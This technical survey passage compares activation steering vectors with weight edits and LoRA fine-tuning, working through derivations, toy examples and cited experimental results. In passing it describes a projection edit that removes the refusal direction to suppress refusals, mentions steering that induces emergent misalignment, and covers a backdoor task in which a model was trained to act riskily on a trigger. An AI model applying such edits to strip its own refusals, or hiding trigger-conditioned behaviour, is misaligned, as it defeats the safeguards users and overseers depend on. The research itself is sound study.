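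The Qwen2.5 models nearly have what is needed. Their attention blocks compute a "value" vector for each token and mix these vectors with weights that sum to one. Adding $\delta$ to the bias of the value vectors therefore shifts every mixture by $\delta$. After multiplication by the block's output matrix $W_O$, this adds the same vector, $W_O\delta$, to the residual stream at every token and for every input. However, the vector is added before the layer's MLP, whose response to it depends on the rest of the activation. Changing the value bias can also produce only some vectors, since the bias in Qwen2.5-7B has 512 entries per layer, compared with 3,584 for the residual stream.

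Gröger and colleagues prove that no change to a block's attention weights or biases can add the same nonzero vector $v$ to the block's output for every input. The proof relies on the rescaling step, which makes the outputs of attention and the MLP independent of the overall length of their input activations.

1. Multiply all the incoming activations by a huge number. Attention's output stays the same, so it becomes negligible beside the activation that the MLP reads, and the MLP responds almost identically with and without the change to attention. The change in attention's own output must therefore supply the whole of $v$.
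2. If attention supplies $v$, the MLP must add nothing further. Its output must stay the same when its input moves along $v$.
3. Start from any activation and move a very long way along $v$. After rescaling, the result is almost the same wherever one started. The MLP would then give one output for every input, which would make it useless, so $v$ must be zero.

The argument is about all nonzero activations, including ones that no text produces. It rules out an exact match, but a close match on real text is still possible. It also doesn't apply to the two Gemma 2 models among the 18, which rescale the outputs of attention and the MLP as well as their inputs.

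### Removing or scaling a direction

One can remove a direction from the activations without any bias. Take a direction $d$ of length 1. To remove it from an activation, one subtracts the component along it, $d(d^\top h)$. If a matrix $W$ writes $Wz$ to the residual stream, removing $d$ from what it writes gives

$$Wz - d\,d^\top Wz = (W - dd^\top W)\,z$$

so a researcher can edit $W$ once and then run the model normally. For example, if $Wz = (5, 0)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component along $d$ is 3, and removing it leaves $(5, 0) - 3d = (3.2, -2.4)$, which is at right angles to $d$.

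*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applies this projection edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the token embedding matrix (which supplies the original token vectors), the output matrix of each attention block and the last matrix of each MLP. Any output biases need the same edit. Since the residual stream is the sum of what these components write, its activations then have no component along $d$. Editing a single layer would remove only that layer's contribution along $d$ and leave what earlier layers wrote.

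With a strength $\gamma$, the edit becomes

$$W' = W - \gamma\,dd^\top W$$

The edit removes the direction at $\gamma = 1$, weakens it when $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and strengthens it when $\gamma$ is below 0. Glass and colleagues use the edit both ways, to suppress refusals and to shorten answers, and then study whether it persists after further training.

The edit scales each contribution to the stream once, so at partial strengths it differs from scaling the whole stream's component along $d$ after every layer. Suppose the token embedding contributes 8 along $d$ and the next three layers contribute nothing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the edited embedding contributes 4, and the component stays at 4. Halving the unedited stream's component after each of the three layers would instead reduce it from 8 to 1. At $\gamma = 1$, both procedures give 0.

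The projection edit also differs from subtracting a steering vector. Subtraction takes the same amount from every activation, so an activation with no trace of the trait ends up with a negative component. The edit removes only the component the model would otherwise have written. As Glass and colleagues point out, strengthening a direction likewise can't create a trait that is absent, because any multiple of a zero component is zero.

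### Rank-1 updates

The change that a projection edit makes, $-\gamma\,dd^\top W$, is the column $-\gamma d$ times the row $d^\top W$. It is therefore a rank-1 matrix, like the smallest LoRA adapters. The general rank-1 update is $\Delta W = ba^\top$, where $b$ is now a direction and not a bias, and its effect is

$$\Delta W x = (a^\top x)\,b$$

As in the earlier LoRA example, the input sets only the strength, here $a^\top x$. *Steer2Edit* (2026) designs weight edits in this form, choosing the output direction, the input direction and the strength one at a time.

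Take $a = (0.5, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$.

| Input $x$ | Strength $a^\top x$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | −0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

On the first two inputs, the update has the same effect as adding the steering vector (0, 0.5). These inputs differ in their second coordinate, but that coordinate doesn't affect their component along $a$. On the third input, the update points in the opposite direction. So a rank-1 update acts like a constant vector only on inputs that have the same component along $a$. An update of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such terms, so it acts like a constant vector only if the strengths of all $r$ terms stay roughly constant.

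To measure how nearly constant an update is, one can split its effect around the average input $\mu$:

$$\Delta W x = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input and the second averages to zero, so their mean squared lengths add up to the mean squared length of their sum. In the example, the constant term accounts for 11% of the total over all three inputs and 100% over the first two, with the same weights.

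Gröger and colleagues made this measurement on rank-8 LoRA adapters that they trained on 26 benchmarks in 18 models. The constant term accounted for 89% on average. They measured at the last token of the prompt and within one benchmark at a time, both of which should make the inputs more alike. Activations have so much in common that even an untrained adapter looks fairly constant. On 17 question-answering and classification tasks, the change that a trained adapter made to the activations for one input had an average cosine of 0.91 with its mean change over all inputs, compared with 0.84 for an adapter with random weights. On nine behaviours, such as answering in French or like a pirate, the figures were 0.84 for trained adapters and 0.66 for random ones. Much of the constancy therefore comes from the inputs rather than from what the adapter learned.

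Going from a shift back to a weight update is easy for one input and ambiguous for many. *Learning without training* (2025), which studies how examples in a prompt can act like weight changes, characterises all the rank-1 updates that produce a shift $\delta$ at an input $x$:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta\,w^\top}{w^\top x}$$

for any vector $w$ with $w^\top x \neq 0$. The smallest such update has $w = x$. For $\delta = (0, 0.5)$ and $x = (1, 0)$, that choice gives the update in the example above. Choosing $w = (1, 1)$ instead gives another update with the same effect on (1, 0), but on (1, 1) it adds (0, 1) instead of (0, 0.5). Observing how activations move on one prompt therefore doesn't determine the weight update, or what the update will do on the next prompt.

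### Small changes to a gated MLP

The cases so far concern the point where a layer writes its output. A weight update inside the MLP passes through a nonlinear function first, and then an exact match with a steering vector is no longer available in general. Adila and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of an effect that is proportional to a small change. They work with the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

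$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(g) \odot u, \qquad g = W_g h, \quad u = W_u h$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The block computes two vectors from the same activation, uses one to gate the other, and multiplies the result by $W_d$.

Suppose one steers in front of the MLP, so that $h$ becomes $h + \Delta h$. By the product rule, the output changes by approximately

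$$W_d\big[(\phi'(g) \odot u) \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

The first term comes from the change in the gate and the second from the change in what it multiplies. If one fine-tunes the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[(\phi'(g) \odot u) \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(g) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

The brackets have the same form, with $\Delta W_g\,h$ in place of $W_g\,\Delta h$ and $\Delta W_u\,h$ in place of $W_u\,\Delta h$. The extra term $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ comes from the change to the last matrix. It acts after the nonlinear function, and steering before the MLP produces no corresponding term.

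For an example with single numbers, let all three weights equal 1 and let $h = 2$. Let $\phi$ be the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Then $g = u = 2$ and the output is 4. Steering by $\Delta h = 0.1$ raises the output by 0.4 to first order, and by 0.41 exactly. Raising $W_g$ and $W_u$ by 0.05 each has the same effect, because $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. If $W_d$ also rises by 0.1, the extra term adds another $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$.

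The example also shows that a constant vector isn't enough to match the fine-tune, because the steering has to grow in proportion to the activation. At $h = 1$, the same changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ move $g$ and $u$ by only 0.05, so the matching $\Delta h$ is 0.05 instead of 0.1. *First-Order Steering* (2026) obtains fixed vectors from LoRA adapters by averaging, which removes this dependence on the input but makes each vector a compromise between inputs.

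With full-sized matrices, even steering that varies with the input may not match the brackets exactly. An exact match requires a $\Delta h$ that satisfies both $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. The MLP's hidden layer is usually several times wider than the residual stream, so there are many more equations than entries in $\Delta h$. The shared form of the two expansions doesn't by itself guarantee a solution.

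### Where to steer within a layer

Steering after the MLP avoids the problem of the extra term, because one can add $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ directly to the output. Adila and colleagues steer later, after the whole block, when the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. If $h'$ is the stream after attention, the block's output is $h' + \text{GLU}(h')$, so changes to attention also affect it through $h'$.

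Adding a fixed vector after the MLP gives the same result as adding it after the block, since $h' + (\text{GLU}(h') + v)$ equals $(h' + \text{GLU}(h')) + v$. The choice matters for an adapter, a small trained module that computes what to add from its input activation. After the MLP, the adapter's input is only $\text{GLU}(h')$. If $W_d$ is zero, this input is always zero, so the adapter can add only a constant. An adapter placed after the block takes the whole stream, $h' + \text{GLU}(h')$, as input.

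In a small Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande, a test of commonsense fill-in-the-blank questions, the average length of the MLP's output was 40–70% that of the block's output, depending on the layer. This shows that an adapter placed after the MLP misses a large part of the stream. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can cover at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning, but the measurement doesn't quite support that, because it compares the lengths of outputs rather than how far fine-tuning moves them.

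However, an adapter after the block can't always imitate one after the MLP. Suppose the MLP outputs 1 for one input and −1 for another, while the stream it's added to contains −1 and 1. Both sums are 0, so an adapter that reads the sum gives the same output for both inputs. Adila and colleagues derive the error for the general case, where adapters multiply what they read by a matrix. The error depends on the angles between the pattern that the adapter after the MLP produces across inputs and the patterns available in the sum. It is small if inputs with similar MLP outputs are also similar in the stream as a whole.

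### Functions that only one method can express

Adila and colleagues also prove that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, even with the best possible adapter of this kind. They simplify a block to $x + W_2F(x)$, where $F(x)$ stands for the features inside the MLP. Fine-tuning changes $W_2$, and steering multiplies the whole output by a matrix:

$$(I + S)\big(x + (W_2 + \Delta W)F(x)\big)$$

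Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $S$ is the steering adapter. When $S = 0$, fine-tuning can reweight the features but can't change the term $x$. When $\Delta W = 0$, steering can rescale and mix the outputs, but it acts on the sum $x + W_2F(x)$ and can't separate the two terms.

Their example has two dimensions, with the input on the first axis and $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$. The base model outputs

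$$(x + \text{ReLU}(x),\ 0)$$

which is (2, 0) for $x = 1$ and (−1, 0) for $x = -1$. The two methods can turn this into

$$\text{fine-tuning: } (x + \alpha_1\text{ReLU}(x),\ \alpha_2\text{ReLU}(x))$$

$$\text{steering: } (\beta_1(x + \text{ReLU}(x)),\ \beta_2(x + \text{ReLU}(x)))$$

Suppose the task is to copy $\text{ReLU}(x)$ into the second coordinate, so that it is 1 for $x = 1$ and 0 for $x = -1$. Fine-tuning does this with $\alpha_2 = 1$. Steering needs $\beta_2 = 0.5$ to give 1 at $x = 1$, but then it gives −0.5 instead of 0 at $x = -1$. Now suppose the task is to reverse the sign of the output. Steering does this with $\beta_1 = -1$. Fine-tuning can't, because the ReLU is zero at $x = -1$, so the first coordinate stays at −1 whatever $\alpha_1$ is.

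Together, the two methods can produce almost any combination of $x$ and $F(x)$. For example, we can get $3x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ in the first coordinate by using fine-tuning to cut the weight on the ReLU to a third and steering to triple the result.

At $x = 0$, a fixed steering vector $v$ moves the output from (0, 0) to $v$, whereas neither of the formulas above can change the output there. But a fixed vector can't accomplish either of the two tasks, because it adds the same amount at $x = 1$ and at $x = -1$.

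The proof holds $F$ fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features and the layers before and after, so a whole model has more ways to avoid these limits than a single simplified block. In practice, fine-tuning and steering often learn similar changes. When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and a steering adapter together in Llama 3.2 1B, the shifts they produced were highly correlated. They then forced the two adapters to write in directions at right angles. This combination was best or tied for best in five of nine comparisons with full fine-tuning, LoRA and steering alone, though its lead was usually less than a percentage point.

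### How far the approximation holds

A first-order approximation gets worse as the change grows. In the single-number example, steering by $\Delta h = 1$ raises the output by 5, while the first-order estimate is 4. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is local and may not hold for large changes. To support it, they report that adapters with a nonlinear function did about as well as linear ones on Winogrande in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. This shows that an adapter proportional to the activation is flexible enough, but not that the changes it makes are small.

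Xu and colleagues varied the strength directly. They trained weight updates, LoRA adapters and steering vectors for the same concepts in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, each at a single layer, and then scaled each one up and down. For every question $q$ they had one answer $A_p$ that shows the concept and one answer $A_n$ that shows its opposite. They measured the model's preference between the two,

$$\log\frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

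and also how much probability it gave to the two answers together, as a sign of whether it was still writing sensible text.

All three kinds of edit showed the same pattern. The preference at first rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, as a first-order approximation would predict, then levelled off. The joint probability of the answers was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues think that strong edits push activations out of the region they occupied during training, so that later layers can no longer process them properly. They derived a curve from this idea that fits most of the data with $R^2$ above 0.95. But the curve has up to nine adjustable constants, so the good fit isn't strong evidence for the explanation.

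The curves describe outputs, so two edits could follow the same curve while moving the activations in different directions. The curves also don't help much in choosing a vector. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, the unedited Gemma model scored 50%. Ordinary training raised the score to 100% with weight updates or LoRA, and to 97% with a steering vector. A difference-in-means vector reached only 53%.

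### Accuracy with and without dependence on the input

The best-known result of Adila and colleagues is that steering comes close to full fine-tuning. They placed a small adapter after every block,

$$h \leftarrow h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

where $W_1$ reduces the activation to eight numbers and $W_2$ expands them again. In the main experiments $\phi$ did nothing, so the adapter was linear. Averaged over six benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and list processing, its accuracy was within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% of the parameters. (The range is 0.4–1.5% in the abstract that Adila and colleagues published with the ICML conference.) The advantage over LoRA depended on the model. In the two models with about a billion parameters, the adapter beat LoRA on average, but in Qwen3 4B it was 0.9 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA was 0.8 points above.

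These adapters add a vector that depends on $h$, as LoRA does, so they are not steering vectors in the usual sense. The result shows that a small edit to the activations can replace a large edit to the weights, but it doesn't show that adding a constant vector can. Adila and colleagues also tested one fixed vector per layer, and a rank-1 adapter, which adds a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the activation. The numbers below are average differences from full fine-tuning in percentage points.

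| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-1 adapter | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Letting the strength vary helped in three of the four models. The fixed vector's largest loss was 11.8 points, for Qwen3 4B on ListOps, a task that involves evaluating long nested expressions. The rank-1 adapter lost more there (13.5 points), so one direction may not be enough for it.

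Fixed vectors do better in some other experiments. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added a trainable vector at the end of every layer, in effect giving the models the output biases they lacked. They trained these vectors by reinforcement learning on maths problems. On the GSM8K benchmark of school maths, the vectors raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% for full training and 74.2% for LoRA. The instruction-tuned version started at 66.0% and reached 87.2% with either the vectors or full training, and 85.4% with LoRA.

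## Converting a weight update into a steering vector

Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors from scratch, but one can also calculate a steering vector from an existing LoRA adapter. The simplest way is to multiply its weight update $BA$ by an average input. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) computes $BA\mu$ at each adapted layer, where $\mu$ is the mean activation entering the layer on examples of the adapter's task, and rescales the result to length 1. It uses these vectors to choose between adapters, not to steer, but one could steer with $BA\mu$ because it is the constant part of the adapter's effect.

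That works for a single matrix, but a typical adapter changes several in each block, and their outputs pass through nonlinear functions before reaching the residual stream. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues handle this with a derivative in *First-Order Steering*.

### Differentiating the activation

1. Multiply the adapter by a number $s$, so that each adapted matrix becomes $W + s\,\Delta W$. At $s = 0$ this is the original model and at $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one.
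2. Let $x$ be the activation entering layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell(x, s)$ the activation leaving it. Compute $\partial h_\ell/\partial s$ at $s = 0$, which gives the direction and speed at which the activation starts to move as one turns the adapter on.
3. Average this derivative over $M$ prompts:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial s}(x_m, 0)$$

4. Add $s\,v_\ell$ to the activations of the original model.

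For example, the single-number gated MLP from the previous section, with every weight equal to 1, outputs $h^2$ for a positive input $h$. If the adapter at full strength raises both $W_g$ and $W_u$ by 0.5, then at strength $s$ the output becomes $(1 + 0.5s)^2h^2$.

| Input $h$ | Output at $s=0$ | Output at $s=1$ | Full change | Derivative at $s=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
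| 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The steering vector is the average derivative over the two inputs, 2.5. This is twice the value needed for the first input and half the value needed for the second.

### The derivative and the full difference

The more obvious method is to steer with the fine-tuning shift. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does this, averaging the shift within each prompt and then across prompts so that long prompts don't get more weight. In the example, the shift is 3.125, the average of 1.25 and 5.

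For one layer with a fixed input, the two quantities are related by

$$h_\ell(x, 1) - h_\ell(x, 0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial s}(x, s)\,ds$$

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's measures the full change, whereas first-order steering extrapolates from the initial rate of change. The average difference is better for copying the fine-tuned activations at full strength, because the mean minimises squared error.

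The derivative is easier to combine. If one adapter changes $W_g$ and another changes $W_u$, the derivative for both together is exactly the sum of the two separate derivatives, so one can add vectors for any number of behaviours. But the adapters' effects in the fine-tuned model may not add in this way. At $h = 2$, raising either weight alone by 0.5 changes the output by 2, and raising both changes it by 5, whereas adding either the two derivatives or the two full differences gives 4.

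Subtracting whole-model activations also captures the changes made by earlier layers. Kunda and colleagues hold $x$ fixed, so their vector captures only the effect of the adapters in layer $\ell$. *Steer Like the LLM* also separates accumulated from local shifts, but for prompts, and finds that the accumulated shift begins to level off around the layer that Chen and colleagues had chosen for steering with persona vectors. Accumulated differences therefore suit steering at one layer. Adding them at every layer would count the early changes repeatedly, and using local derivatives avoids this.

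Kunda and colleagues didn't use the averaged difference as a baseline, so their experiment can't show which of the two makes the better steering vector.

### Two sources of error

The first error comes from curvature in $s$: the activation may speed up, slow down or turn as the adapter gets stronger. For several adapters with strengths $\mathbf{s} = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, Taylor's theorem bounds the error $r$ by

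$$\|r(\mathbf{s})\| \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sup \|H_{\mathbf{s}}h_{\ell,i}\|_F\,\|\mathbf{s}\|^2$$

Here $H_{\mathbf{s}}h_{\ell,i}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the activation's $i$-th entry with respect to the strengths. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the supremum is the largest value along the path from zero to $\mathbf{s}$. In the example, the second derivative at $h = 2$ is 2, so the bound is 1, which equals the gap between 5 and 4.

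The second error comes from replacing each prompt's derivative with the average. If $L$ is the largest distance between two input activations and $Q$ is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial s}(x_m,0) - v_\ell\right\|^2 \le \frac{L^2Q^2}{2}$$

In the example the left side is 2.25 and the bound is about 8, so it can be loose.

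$Q$ also involves second derivatives, but with respect to the input and the strength together, so a small enough Hessian over these two variables limits both errors. Kunda and colleagues present this as a theoretical measure of steering accuracy that other methods lack. They don't report the Hessian's size in any of their models, so it is unclear whether the size predicts which vectors will work.

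A first-order approximation ignores curvature, and this can lose much of a weight update's effect. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned CLIP image models on eight tasks, then applied the weight updates to a first-order approximation of each model. The approximation kept the dependence on the input, so only curvature could cause a loss. Adding all eight updates to one model raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, but only to 57.1% in the approximation. For two other models, the approximation kept about half of the improvement. The loss should be smaller for a single layer, because approximating the whole network lets the effects of curvature build up across many layers.

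Training the approximation itself avoids the mismatch and reached 76.5% in the first model. But according to *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026), this doubles the computation needed to train and run the model, and can hurt performance on individual tasks.

Another option, which may take less compute, is to keep the weight update small. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and penalised distance from the starting weights. On a sentiment task, relaxing the penalty from its strongest to its weakest setting increased that distance from 0.29 to 1.59, and the gap between the model's outputs and their first-order approximation grew from 1.71 to 3.40. The gap doesn't always grow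 with distance, since with no penalty the distance was 2.52 but the gap was 2.79. A fairly strong penalty barely reduced accuracy, from 91.6% to 91.2%.

Recomputing the vector for every prompt removes the averaging error. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) does this without training an adapter. It calculates one step of gradient descent on a few examples of the desired behaviour, moves the weights a tiny distance along that step, and scales up the resulting change in the activations for the current prompt. Unlike a fixed vector, this takes two runs of the model per prompt and may require storing a gradient as large as the model itself.

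### HeRD-Merging

Kunda and colleagues try to reduce both errors with a second method, Hessian Regularized Differentiable Merging, or HeRD-Merging. To the plain sum of two adapters, it adds a low-rank correction matrix $R$ that switches on only when both behaviours do:

$$\Delta W(s_1, s_2) = s_1\,\Delta W_1 + s_2\,\Delta W_2 + \eta\,s_1s_2\,R$$

Three behaviours need four corrections, one for each pair and one for all three. Training first fixes $\eta$ at 1 and uses gradient descent to adjust the corrections so that the combined model's next-token probabilities match a blend of the single-behaviour models' probabilities. It then fixes the corrections and uses least squares to choose each $\eta$ between 0 and 1. This second stage penalises curvature in the strengths, variation of the derivative between prompts, poor blending and large corrections. Kunda and colleagues measure the curvature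 and variation relative to the size of the derivative, since otherwise just shrinking the adapters' effect could lower both.

The derivative of $s_1s_2R$ is zero when both strengths are zero, so first-order steering, taken literally, would give the same vectors with or without the corrections. Kunda and colleagues therefore differentiate with respect to the weights and apply that derivative to the whole of $\Delta W(s_1, s_2)$. This gives each correction its own steering vector, which they add, scaled by $\eta s_1s_2$, whenever both behaviours are on.

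When only one behaviour is on, every correction is zero, so HeRD-Merging doesn't change that behaviour's vector. It can only help when behaviours are combined.

### Three writing styles in three models

Kunda and colleagues chose three styles that a model can mix freely: answering through heavy, overcomplicated analogies, putting everything in bullet points, and writing in archaic, exaggerated language. They used GPT-5.5 to produce about 10,000 training conversations in each style. They trained a separate rank-8 adapter for each style on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 4 E2B. They averaged the derivatives over prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

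Each steering method acted at one layer, chosen by how well the activations there separated texts with the style from texts without it. Each model wrote 100 answers for each of the eight on/off combinations of the three styles. Three fine-tuned classifiers, all at least 99.85% accurate on held-out examples, checked the answers for the styles. A method's adherence to a style is the share of answers that show the style, over the four combinations where it is switched on. The table gives the average adherence over the three styles, in per cent.

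| Method, at one layer | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, HeRD-Merging | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| First-order, plain adapters | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 25.4 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| ODESteer | 9.0 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 23.2 |

Linear-AcT, the best of the other baselines overall, scales and shifts each coordinate of the activations so that they resemble those of the target examples. ODESteer moves each activation in ten small steps, each depending on its current value.

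The large average lead comes mostly from Qwen, where first-order steering with HeRD-Merging beat the best baseline by 39.3 points. The lead was 3.3 points on Mistral and only 0.7 on Gemma. Analogies were the hardest style. First-order steering produced them in about 43% of Qwen's answers and 17% of Mistral's, but only 0.5% of Gemma's. No other method got above 2% on Gemma.

HeRD-Merging's advantage over plain adapters is also concentrated in Qwen (9.3 points, compared with 1.8 and 0.2 in the other two models). Most of Qwen's gain is in one style, archaic language, where adherence rose from 56.2% to 77.8%. The corrections do nothing when that style is used alone, so its three combinations with other styles must have improved by about 29 points on average.

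Kunda and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered models show each style. This omission matters most for bullet points. RE-Control, a baseline that scored 0.4% for analogies and 5.7% for archaic language, scored 32.6% for bullet points, so the models probably use them in about a third of their answers without steering. Kunda and colleagues also don't score coherence. On Mistral, ODESteer had the highest adherence for bullet points (70.8%), but the sample answer they print for it is a short string of stray characters.

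### One layer or all of them

When Kunda and colleagues instead added the adapters to the weights by task arithmetic, average adherence was 78.2%, compared with 42.6% for the plain first-order vectors. HeRD-Merging raised adherence to 79.9%. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also found that weight edits were stronger than activation steering. They often controlled behaviour further from the training data before general capabilities suffered.

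The gap of 35.6 points has two causes. The adapters acted at every layer, while the steering vectors acted at only one. The conversion also substituted a constant first-order estimate for a response that varies with the input. In an appendix, Kunda and colleagues steer at all layers at once, using vectors from the same adapters that scored 78.2%. This removes the difference in layers, so the remaining gap should be due to the conversion. The results without HeRD-Merging are as follows.

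| Average adherence (%) | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at one layer | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Vectors at all layers | 76.4 | 32.6 | 33.7 | 47.6 |
| Adapters in the weights | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 78.2 |

Even with the layers matched, 30.6 points of the 35.6-point gap between the vectors and the weights remain. The vectors come within 13 points of the weights on Qwen, but fall 44 points short on Mistral and 35 on Gemma. On Mistral and Gemma, only 0.3% of answers contain analogies when the vectors are used, compared with 77.5% and 62.3% for the weights.

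The effect of steering at all layers instead of one is harder to interpret, because the single-layer runs seem to have used different adapters. Kunda and colleagues measured how widely the vectors' squared length is spread across the layers. The effective number of layers was 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Steering at all layers gained 21 points for Qwen but 1.9 for Gemma, the opposite of what we would expect if missing layers were the main problem.

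Steering at more layers can help by itself. In *PIVOT* (2026), which steers a model towards particular teaching moves, vectors at 12 layers outperformed a single vector of the same total size for every move. But steering at more layers can also fail, as it did on Mistral. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes one way this happens. Steering an early layer changes the activations that reach later layers, but the vectors for those later layers were fitted to unsteered activations. First-order vectors have the same weakness, since each derivative is calculated with the original model's input.

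The combined steering strength may also be too high. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered four layers of a Llama model at equal strength and found that perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose by 143 while the traits became slightly weaker. With a different rule for setting the strengths, perplexity rose by only 3 and the traits became stronger. Kunda and colleagues kept every active style at full strength, so tuning the strengths might close some of the remaining gap.

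The input-dependent adapters that Adila and colleagues trained after every block nearly matched full fine-tuning, so the gap isn't inherent to editing activations. It must come from curvature, from averaging, or from how errors in one layer affect the next, and the all-layer results don't show how much each contributes. Two more runs with the same adapters would help separate them. One would replace each layer's average derivative with its average full change, removing the curvature error within the layer. The other would compute a separate derivative for every prompt, removing the averaging error.

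## How much of a fine-tune's effect one constant vector carries

The vectors in *First-Order Steering* lost much of the adapters' effect, but another choice of constant might have kept more. Researchers have compared constant vectors with fine-tunes in three ways. They add the fine-tuning shift to the original model to test whether it is sufficient for the new behaviour, and remove it from the fine-tuned model to test whether it is necessary. They also train a vector on the fine-tune's data, with the model's weights frozen, to test whether any constant vector could produce that behaviour, even if the fine-tune produced it differently.

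If $S$ is a model's score for the behaviour, the share of the fine-tune's effect that a vector recovers is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{vector}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{ft}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

If fine-tuning raises the score from 20 to 60 and the vector raises it from 20 to 50, $R$ is 0.75. $R$ can exceed 1. Two models with the same score can still give different answers.

A vector can be sufficient to produce a fine-tuned behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever either of two numbers in its activations exceeds 1, and fine-tuning raises both from 0 to 2. Adding 2 to one of them in the original model makes it flatter the user. Subtracting 2 from the same number in the fine-tuned model doesn't stop the flattery, because the other number is still above 1.

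### Adapters that write along one line

Some of the clearest evidence for constant shifts comes from out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model uses information its training data only implied. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four such tasks.

| Task | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choices between a risky and a safe option, always made the same way | Does the model describe itself as risky or safe? |
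| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities | Can the model name the city and answer questions about it? |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | Can the model describe the function in words and code? |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if the prompt contains a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Does the model report that it has a backdoor? |

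The experiments used rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLP blocks, either in every layer or in only one. For risky and safe choices, an adapter in one well-chosen layer did as well as adapters in every layer. For locations and functions, the single-layer adapter did better, since the all-layer adapters hardly passed the test, probably because they overfitted the training data.

Wang and colleagues then recorded what a one-layer adapter added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They computed the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of these 40 vectors. On the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all the values were close to 1.

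So the adapter's output lay along a single line, even on text unrelated to its training, but it may not have been the same vector each time. A rank-1 adapter would pass this test perfectly even if its output varied widely in size and changed sign. Some of the similarity may also come from the inputs, as it did for Gröger and colleagues' untrained adapters.

Replacing the adapter with a constant vector is a better test. Wang and colleagues averaged the directions of the adapter's outputs on the training data, then set the vector's length to the outputs' average projection onto that average direction. For the function $3x + 2$, adding this vector at early layers let the model describe the function, though less reliably and to a lesser degree than the adapter did.

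Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the LoRA adapters on all three tasks that had no backdoor. But for locations and functions, they added the constant vector only at the tokens of the codename, which helped because its placement then depended on the input.

They think the original model already represents concepts like London or caution and uses these representations for many purposes, so fine-tuning only has to find a direction that activates the right one. The new behaviour then appears wherever the model uses the concept. The direction the adapter learned for safe choices fits this idea. The ten tokens it promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet".

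### How a constant vector can act conditionally

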